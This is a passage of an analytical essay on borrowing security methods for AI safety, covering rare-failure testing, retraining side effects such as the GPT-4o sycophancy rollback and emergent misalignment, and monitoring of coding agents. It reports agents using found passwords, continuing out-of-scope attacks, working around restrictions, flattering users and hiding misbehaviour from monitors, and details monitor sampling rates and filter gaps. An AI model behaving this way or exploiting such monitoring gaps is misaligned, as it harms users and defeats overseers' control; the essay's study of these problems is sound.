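This reply rules out deterrence and vetting for motives, but many other insider controls remain useful because they don't depend on why the model misbehaves. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and limiting the harm they could do if both fail. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) likewise pairs "zero trust", the security principle of verifying every user and every action, with continued testing of models after release, though it admits that the two fields don't match perfectly.

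Testing may even work better on models than on people. An employer can't give a job applicant 10,000 realistic chances to steal and count how many the applicant takes, but a developer can do this with a model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" only for agents that behave correctly under evaluation and misbehave later. Its claim that no test before release can detect such a threat is therefore true only by definition, and doesn't establish how many real models are like this. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, describe similar behaviour in malicious software. Some of it checks whether it is running on the kind of simulated computer that analysts use, and does nothing harmful if it is.

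Williams-King and colleagues also apply security lessons to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. They compare it to a weakness in internet routing, where networks announce which destinations they can reach and a dishonest operator can divert other people's traffic by announcing false routes. A model in training can exploit a loophole in its scoring without any dishonest intent. If the developer closes that loophole, further training may reinforce the use of another, much like threat shifting. Shah and colleagues warn for the same reason that training a model against its monitor could lead it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. So a developer designing a score or a monitor should consider how an attacker would get around it, even when there is no attacker.

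### Five hundred failures a day

Suppose an AI assistant has 500 million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every million. That makes about 500 failures a day with nobody trying to cause them. A modest round of testing would almost certainly miss them. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the developer would need about three million test conversations without a failure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives this kind of repeated exposure as one reason near-perfect alignment may not be good enough.

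For accidents like these, the expected harm is the failure rate times the number of conversations times the average harm per failure. Halving any of the three halves the total. The developer could retrain the model to fail less often, keep it from answering medical questions, or have a person check its advice before anyone acts on it. A filter that catches 90% of the failures would reduce them from 500 a day to 50.

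An attacker changes the calculation, because an attacker chooses the input. The average rate of one in a million could arise in very different ways:

| How the failures arise | Accidental failures a day | Tries an attacker needs | Tries needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of failure | 500 | About 2.3 million | About 23 million |
| The model fails 10% of the time on one rare kind of request, which comes up 5,000 times a day, and never otherwise | 500 | 22 | About 230 |

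The number of tries is how many an attacker would need for a 90% chance of success, assuming the attacker already knows about the rare request and the filter catches 90% of failures at random. Ordinary users face the same number of failures in both rows, but in the second row an attacker could get past the filter in minutes with a simple program. Qi and colleagues write that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million "might be 100% exploited" by an attacker who controls what leads to it.

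This is why Qi and colleagues associate safety with probabilities and security with worst cases. A developer worried about accidents tries to reduce the average harm, while one worried about attackers tries to reduce the worst harm an attacker could cause. Security researchers often dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it. The filter fails by that standard, even though it prevents 450 accidents a day. Qi and colleagues warn that organisations focused on determined attackers may neglect cheap measures like it.

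Developers can estimate both quantities from the same tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each of a set of test requests would produce a harmful output. They then took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and extrapolated from them to a much larger set. Their "worst-query risk" is the highest probability for any single request, which is what an attacker would look for. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every request once:

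1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability of failure on the first request, and so on. Using 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. The method assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users and a risky one for inventive attackers.

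### Why copies fail together

The number of accidental failures can also jump. If a news story made the rare request in the second row of the table ten times as common for a day, the 500 failures would become 5,000. The number of mistakes made by thousands of separate employees would rarely jump like that, because the employees don't all share the same weakness.

Shared weights also weaken a standard control on insiders, the rule that two people must approve an important action. Suppose a utility requires two employees to approve each large payment, and each of them wrongly approves one bad payment in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will approve the same bad payment about one time in a million. If the utility instead uses two copies of one model with the same error rate, and the errors come from a flaw in the weights, the second copy will tend to approve whatever the first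 one did, so the pair may do little better than one in a thousand. A criminal who finds an invoice that fools one copy can also send it to every other company that uses the model. The advantage of shared weights is that a developer who finds a flaw in one copy knows that all the others have it too.

How much a second copy helps depends on whether the model makes the same error each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into bias, meaning consistent errors, and variance, meaning errors that differ from run to run:

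error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering any question wrong on each run, independently of its other runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs cuts its error rate to about 10%. If it instead always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, the error rate stays at 20%.

Hägele and colleagues found that a larger share of models' errors came from variance when the models reasoned or acted for longer. They therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the insider analogy is weaker, and a second opinion from the same model is more useful than the payment example suggests. But they tested models from 2025, which were much less capable than the best models now.

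*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published online, objects that Hägele and colleagues define "incoherence" technically but then discuss it as if it had its everyday meaning. This concern seems fair. An agent might try to steal money every time and succeed half the time. If a successful theft counts as an error of 1 and anything else as 0, the agent's average error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias squared and 0.25 is variance. Half of its error would count as incoherence, although it pursued the same goal every time.

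### Safety engineering as another source of methods

Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals have spent decades dealing with unintended failures. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that these engineers' methods often suit AI harms better than security methods do. Safety engineering aims to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, whereas security aims to protect the system from outside threats.

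Khlaaf criticises proposals to rank AI harms with security scoring schemes such as DREAD, which rates a weakness by its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Such scores are subjective, and they rate individual weaknesses when the problem may be the overall design. They are also hard to apply when there is no attacker. If an assistant gives harmful advice unprompted, one assessor might rate its exploitability as zero because nobody is exploiting anything, and another might give it the maximum because the harm takes no effort to cause.

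Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. For the utility's complaints agent, the harm might be that strangers get customers' bank details. The analyst identifies a condition that would make this possible, such as the agent being able to attach a file that covers more than one customer. The analyst then lists possible causes, including a hidden instruction, a dishonest employee, and a database that returns more than the agent asked for. After estimating the hazard's likelihood and severity, the analyst looks for a safeguard. Here, the email program could refuse any attachment with more than one account number, which would work for every listed cause. Khlaaf treats attacks as one type of hazard, so threat modelling can be part of this analysis.

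*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a more elaborate method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to advanced AI. STPA examines who or what controls each process, which commands they can give, and what information they get back. For example, an employee might have to approve the agent's emails but see only a summary that leaves out attachments. An attachment containing the bank details could then be sent even if the employee, the agent and the email program all worked as designed. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. At the time, the leading AI companies did not describe any structured method of hazard analysis in detail.

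Safety engineering also has serious gaps, some of which Khlaaf acknowledges. Engineers usually know roughly how often a valve sticks, and they can prove that some software will never open the valve at the wrong moment. Nobody can yet estimate failure rates that well for a large model's behaviour, or prove that it will never fail in a given way, because its developer designs the training process but doesn't directly design what the model learns from it. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are a first step towards estimating the rates, but an error of a factor of ten would be unacceptable for an aircraft part.

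Safety engineers also normally define the conditions in which a system should work. A self-driving car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets in snow. A general-purpose assistant has no such limits, so Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each use. This is feasible for a complaints agent but much harder for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

Safety engineering is less effective against anything that searches for gaps. Engineers can design a dam for the worst flood expected in a thousand years because floods don't seek out weak dams.

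### Sorting three cases

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI assistant that praises bad investment plans, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred agreeable ones. There is no attacker, so asking who would attack the bank this way doesn't help it assess the risk. The bank needs to know how often the assistant endorses a plainly bad plan, how many customers ask, and how much they lose. Since every copy of the assistant shares the tendency, a single update can spread it to all customers at once, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did with flattery in 2025.

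Next, suppose a customer tells the assistant that he is an auditor and needs to see his neighbour's balance. Here the bank does have an attacker, so the usual security questions apply. Even if the trick fails 99% of the time, it will probably work eventually if he can repeat it all afternoon. The bank should give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's account, which would also prevent accidental disclosures.

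The third case falls between the other two. The bank tells an agent to reconcile its accounts by midnight. The agent can't access one of the ledgers, so it uses an administrator's password that someone left in a file. Nobody attacked the bank, but the failure wasn't random either, because breaking the rule helped the agent finish the task. Großmann cites a real example from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, partly because the task was otherwise impossible.

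The bank can do a kind of threat modelling that starts from the agent's task instead of an attacker's motive. It can ask which forbidden shortcuts would help a stuck agent, and close them by removing stray passwords and narrowing permissions. It cannot deter an agent as it might deter an employee, but it can count how often its agents get stuck and how often they then break a rule, and use those rates to decide which tasks to give them.

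## Models that change with each round of training

The bank's count of how often its agents break rules applies only to the model the bank tested. If the supplier retrains that model next month, the rate may double or fall to almost nothing, and the bank won't know until it counts again.

Retraining provides a separate argument against borrowing from security, one that applies even when there is an attacker. A security finding is useful because it applies to a known version of a program, and a patch can then remove the fault while changing almost nothing else. Retraining a model, by contrast, may bring back a fault the developer had fixed, create a new one in an unrelated behaviour, or make earlier test results obsolete.

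### A patch compared with retraining

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fault that a patch can fix. Microsoft's AI red team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Anyone can check this fix by looking at the version number and uploading the same file again, and the same fix works for every other company with the old version. This is partly why fast patching does so well in the insurance data.

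The team found harmful outputs much harder to deal with. When a prompt produced one, the testers often didn't know why the model had produced it, how likely it was to do so again, or which other prompts would have the same effect. To measure gender stereotypes in an image generator, they had to send each prompt 50 times and label the people in the pictures by hand. A retrained generator might produce fewer stereotypes, but nobody could tell from its version number whether the fault was gone.

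Sometimes a developer can identify the training responsible for a problem and leave it out next time, which is the closest thing to a patch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents, and that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, the new model no longer showed the same misconduct, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals, apparently because the training had also made Opus 4.7 harder to cheat.

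Other behaviours also changed between the two versions. Anthropic measured how often prompt injections succeeded, with and without the extra safeguards it puts around its products:

| Where the agent worked | Opus 4.7, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.7, safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer's desktop | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Writing code | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.43% | 2.09% |
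| Browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The figures are the share of single attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting. The rows are not comparable with each other because the attacks differed. Testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, which favours Opus 4.8 in that comparison. On the desktop, an attacker with 200 attempts and no safeguards to face succeeded in one of 14 test cases against the old version and in seven against the new one. Anthropic does not say that dropping the business training caused the increase.

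Opus 4.8 was ten times less overconfident than Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests. Whether the update made a customer safer therefore depends on how they use the model. On these figures, it made companies safer if their agents browse the web, but less safe if their agents operate desktops.

A developer may also see a problem shrink without knowing why. After several Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic built a simulated copy of one exercise. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training explain the improvement, but found no single root cause. A programmer who has fixed a software fault can usually identify the code that caused it. When a developer doesn't know why a model improved, it has less reason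 to expect the improvement to survive the next round of training.

Behaviour can even change within one round. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that one model probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more as a training run went on, because some of those shortcuts earned a reward. Testing the model early in that run would have made the finished model look safer than it was. This is a problem for outside testers, who may only get access to an unfinished version. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.8.

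### Four ways to correct a model

A developer can correct a behavioural failure without retraining the model. The table compares a software patch with the four main ways to correct a model. The times are rough estimates, except the one day for a rollback, which is how long OpenAI needed in 2025.

| Correction | What it changes | How fast it works | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The faulty code | Hours to weeks | Usually only features that depend on that code |
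| Retraining | The weights | Days to months | Any behaviour |
| New system instruction | Text that the model receives before each conversation | Minutes to hours | Conversations where the model applies the instruction too broadly |
| Filter or permission | What reaches the model, or what its output can do | Minutes for a permission, weeks for a new filter | Legitimate requests and tasks |
| Rollback | Which version runs | About a day for ChatGPT | Improvements made since the old version |

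A system instruction is the easiest correction to try and to undo, but the model may not follow it every time. Limiting the model's permissions is more dependable. If the water utility's complaints agent has no access to bank details, no future version of the model can email them to a stranger.

Filters are less dependable than permissions because many of them are trained models too. In the table of prompt injections, safeguards cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% on the desktop. A company would need to retest a filter for each new use, and probably for each new model.

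Rolling back to an earlier version is the most complete correction because it restores every old behaviour. But it also restores the old faults, and it doesn't fix a fault that every version shares. The developer also needs a version from before the problem began, which may be further back than it seems if the model kept training during an incident.

### What instructions and software can do without retraining

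OpenAI has reported a large improvement in a model's behaviour without a change to its weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the same set of cybersecurity exercises. In August 2026 the company reported that this tendency could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product, the tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level under the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it evaluates research models.

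OpenAI wrote this test after the incident, and it covers only one behaviour. The word "can" suggests that not every result was as good. A customer also can't work out from a ratio how many failures remain. If a model broke into something in 50% of runs, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 50 break-ins in every 10,000 runs. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But the direction of the result is plausible, and Anthropic reports something similar for Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than with no system instruction.

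The result helps the case for borrowing from security, since a developer can apply such a correction quickly and reverse it just as quickly. However, a test result applies only to the combination of weights, instructions and software that was tested, and a change to any of them can make it obsolete. A company that builds a product on the same weights with different instructions can't assume that it gets the 100-fold reduction. OpenAI didn't get the benefit in July because it ran the evaluations without those protections.

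### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of retraining gone wrong involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from the week of the rollback, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave much more detail on 2 May.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

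Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert hands-on testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

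Another weakness of the trial was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training rewarded. If people click thumbs up when a model flatters them, flattery will score well in both the training and the trial. The trial was therefore unlikely to reveal this fault, however many users took part.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system instruction to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

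Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. OpenAI's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. A maturity model that scored companies on having a written policy against sycophancy would have given OpenAI the top score, but the policy had no accompanying test.

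OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unwanted personality could now block a release even if the user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy to its release tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early stage for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

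Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI noticed the problem, limited it, restored the old version and reviewed what had happened, as a security team would. The rollback worked because the old version was still available and the problem was obvious within days. If a fault took six months to notice, every version the company could restore might contain it.

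### Narrow training with wide effects

It isn't very surprising that a model trained to please users became a flatterer, but researchers have also found side effects with no obvious connection to the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they gave it a little further training on a narrow task. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

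The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect, which apparently depended on what the examples implied about whoever was giving the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original control experiment, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder for developers to find in training data. The effect also appeared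 when the researchers trained a model by rewarding wrong answers rather than by showing it examples of them.

The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by this measure. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code, trained it further on 200 harmless examples, and no longer found any misalignment. In the paper on persona subspaces, blocking a pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning prevented the effect, cutting broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. The pattern existed before the fine-tuning, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. A developer might therefore be able to watch for such patterns during retraining. But Domingues and colleagues note that some treatments only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

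These percentages are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the cut-off for a bad answer. Domingues and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison, with eight models, 13 training datasets and 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers had misbehaviour rates close to zero, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misbehaviour. Two models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, which is another reason for a company not to rely on a single score.

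*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more sceptical account. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the effect was brittle and sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely because of differences in response length. Once the researchers had evened these out, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. These results weaken the claim that narrow training reliably makes a model malicious. Developers still have reason to worry, though, if something as trivial as the length of the examples can influence whether a fault comes back.

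Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, so they don't show how often ordinary retraining does this. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training that taught a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not make the model broadly malicious. Ordinary updates probably have much smaller side effects, but a developer still can't safely skip the other tests because an update only concerned programming.

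### What it costs to test every version

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it meets a certain kind of situation, independently of other times. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Under the same formula, a bound of one in a million requires the three million failure-free trials mentioned earlier, for just one kind of situation and one version of the model. A developer that releases six updates a year and wants this bound for ten kinds of situation would need 180 million trials a year.

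A large developer may be able to afford three million test conversations if they are short. If each cost one cent to run and grade, the total would be $30,000, which is little for such a company. But the runs in which Claude models attacked real systems each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A single agent would need more than 3,400 years to complete three million ten-hour runs. A developer can run many agents in parallel, but would still have to pay for all that computing.

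Comparing two versions of a model also takes many trials. If the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a developer needs about 23,500 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance.

Developers do far fewer tests and choose them carefully. Anthropic's automated audit consists of about 2,600 investigations per model, in which other models try to provoke bad behaviour across many conversations. If a behaviour never appeared, the formula would put its rate at no more than about 0.12% of such investigations. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because the investigators are trying to provoke bad behaviour. It could also be higher in some situation that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's checks before release did not show how badly its models would behave in the security exercises. Anthropic had never tested its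 models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

If consecutive versions tend to behave alike, results from earlier versions can reduce the testing needed for a new one. But the success rate of desktop attacks rose from 0.46% to 7.14% in a single update, so a developer should be cautious about relying on earlier results.

### Ordinary software changes every day too

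A software engineer might object that none of this is special to AI. Large companies change their software many times a day and manage the risk with regression testing and staged release. In regression testing, engineers rerun a collection of tests after each change, often including one for every fault they have ever fixed. In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to more users only if nothing goes wrong.

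Security teams already have to deal with unplanned side effects too. According to OpenAI's technical report, accidental security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. This description also fits the GPT-4o update. OpenAI responds to the problem in its networks by having AI agents attack them continuously to check that the protections still hold.

The objection largely holds for failures that are known, fairly common and easy to recognise. OpenAI can now rerun its sycophancy tests before each release, and Anthropic has added tests based on its own incidents. Microsoft repeatedly red-teamed and repaired its Phi-3 models, although Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair may introduce new risks.

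Staged release can also increase the number of trials. If an assistant has 500 million conversations a day and the developer sends 1% of them to the new version, the developer gets five million trials on the first day. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would then occur about five times, but it would affect real users, and someone would have to find those five conversations among five million. Staged release also does not help much if users like the fault, as they seemed to in OpenAI's trial.

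The comparison with ordinary software is weakest where engineers rely on keeping parts separate. An engineer who changes the billing page can often show that the login code is untouched, so the old login tests still count. Nobody can yet divide a model's weights that way. Tests of models also become less informative over time. Anthropic reports that its newest models resist nearly all the attacks in one established benchmark. For its coding tests it had a stronger attacker trained, so the new results could not be compared with those in earlier reports. Anthropic therefore ran its older models against the new attacker too, which a developer can do only if it has kept them.

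Testing is still useful when a model changes often, but the results cost more and go out of date sooner. An organisation can make its results last longer by relying on the parts of the system that retraining doesn't change. If the utility's email program refuses any attachment with more than one account number, a test of that rule remains valid when the model changes, but a finding that the model rarely attaches such files has to be checked again.

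Customers also need to know when a model has changed. A company that tested ChatGPT on 23 April 2025 had out-of-date results by the 25th, and OpenAI had announced nothing. A customer can ask its supplier for notice of every update and rerun a small set of its own tests each day. A few hundred trials would reveal a large change in a common behaviour, but not a change in a rare one.

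## Monitoring: from security operations centres to watching model behaviour

Tests before release can miss a failure that occurs once in a million sessions, and the results go out of date when the developer retrains the model. The developer can also monitor the model in use, where even rare failures eventually happen. Similarly, security teams have long monitored networks because no amount of testing can rule out an intrusion.

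### How a SOC handles an alert

Suppose a criminal has stolen a clerk's password at the water utility. He logs in at 3 a.m. from another country and starts copying the customer file. The utility's SOC would deal with this roughly as follows:

1. The login system records the account, time and location, and the file server records each file the account opens. Both send these logs to a central database.
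2. Detection software compares the logs with a set of rules. One rule might look for logins from countries where the utility has no staff, and another for accounts that open more than a thousand customer records in an hour. Each match produces an alert.
3. An analyst does triage, which means deciding within a few minutes whether the alert is real and how serious it is. She might check whether the clerk is travelling.
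4. If she can't find an innocent explanation, she escalates the alert to an incident responder, who can disable the account.
5. If it turns out that the clerk was on holiday and only checking her email, the alert was a false positive. The team may then tune the rule, for instance by ignoring foreign logins from staff on leave. This saves work, but the rule will now miss a thief who steals the password of someone on leave.

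The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), produced for the security training company SANS, describes a typical security operations centre (SOC) as having ten full-time staff and found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock.

Few teams write all their own detection rules. In Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), 73% of respondents named security vendors as a source of rules and 56% named open-source communities. Sharing works because criminals reuse their tools, so a rule written after an attack on one company can catch the same gang at another.

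### More alerts than analysts can read

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Fuchs credits the last two figures to the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's report on that survey doesn't include them.

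Fuchs also calculated that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift without a break, to give each alert ten minutes. Crowley's typical team of ten would have about one minute per alert, even if they did nothing else. The SANS Institute's summary names TandemTrace as the sponsor of Fuchs's paper, which uses TandemTrace's platform to illustrate its case for AI assistance, so the sponsor benefits if SOCs look overwhelmed.

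Other evidence supports this, however. False positives were the most common complaint in Lemon's survey, where 73% of respondents called them a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. MEA Tech Watch's *24% of cyber leaders cite lack of enterprise-wide visibility* (2026) describes practitioners with too many unconnected alerts and too little context to act on them. The government organisation in CISA's red team test had this problem when its analysts marked real alerts as false.

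### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI runs a similar process for the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some company systems, and some can inspect the code behind their own safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the full session, including the user's requests, the developer's instructions, the agent's written reasoning, and the agent's commands and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.

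The monitor reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their end and assigns each a category and severity level. Staff then investigate the suspicious sessions. In its first five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

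In one case, an agent met a restriction, tried several ways around it, and eventually switched to an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. Overall, OpenAI found that its models could be too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

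An AI monitor can read every session in full rather than only those that match a rule, which removes one of the main limits on a SOC. Most SOCs are far from using AI this way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

OpenAI's coverage was also high, with less than 0.1% of this traffic unmonitored, but that figure covers only internal coding work. The model that escaped in July's Hugging Face incident was not monitored at all, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that reports 99.9% coverage should therefore also say what it counted as traffic.

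### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed account of how it monitors its staff's use of Claude, including figures on how much the monitors miss. One monitor reads an agent's latest output and reasoning, and for most staff it covers everything from the most widely used agent programs. Another also reads what came before the output, but only for a sample: 25% of the steps in which agents in those programs take an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic.

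Sampling works better in long sessions, where the chance of reading at least one action is higher than the sampling rate for each action. If an agent takes ten actions and the monitor samples each with a 25% chance, the monitor will read at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is only 2%.

The monitors flag about 1% of the traffic they scan, which is far more than people can check. Another automated stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week.

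This filtering can discard real failures. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later stage focused on more dangerous misbehaviour. Anthropic also updates its filters regularly without measuring how many real failures the new version discards. The utility took the same risk when it stopped looking at foreign logins from staff on leave.

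A Google DeepMind prototype reviews coding agents' work after it is done and passes suspicious findings to people. It has analysed about a million tasks, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026), and the company used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. Most flagged events came from agents misunderstanding instructions or being overeager to achieve the user's goal, which is similar to what OpenAI found.

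### Twenty serious sessions in 20 million

Suppose a developer monitors 20 million sessions, and 20 of them involve serious misconduct. The monitor catches 90% of the serious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the harmless ones:

true alerts = 20 × 0.9 = 18

false alerts = 19,999,980 × 0.0001 ≈ 2,000

Reviewers therefore receive about 2,018 alerts, of which one in 112 is real. The monitor correctly clears 99.99% of harmless sessions, but there are a million harmless sessions for every serious one. When the share of serious sessions (the base rate) is this low, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

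The next table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate is 1%, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's monitors flag. The last column adds a second filter that removes 95% of false alarms and keeps 80% of true alarms.

| | False-alarm rate 0.01% | False-alarm rate 1% | 1%, then a second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 18 | 18 | About 14 |
| False alerts | 2,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
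| Share that are real | 1 in 112 | 1 in 11,100 | 1 in 700 |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 336 hours | 33,300 hours | 1,670 hours |

Over five months, the work in the first column would take less than half of one person's time, the second would need about 38 people, and the third about two. The second filter makes the work manageable, but it discards around four of the real cases.

Reducing false alarms would help reviewers more than improving detection. If the monitor in the first column caught 99% of serious sessions instead of 90%, reviewers would see about two more real alerts. If it still caught 90% but raised a tenth as many false alarms, they would have 218 alerts to read instead of 2,018, and one in 12 would be real.

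A base rate of one in a million is plausible for some kinds of misconduct. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs (two in a million), and gives the same limit for unauthorised data transfers. Circumvention of restrictions was more common but still below 0.01%, and all these rates exclude any misconduct the monitors missed.

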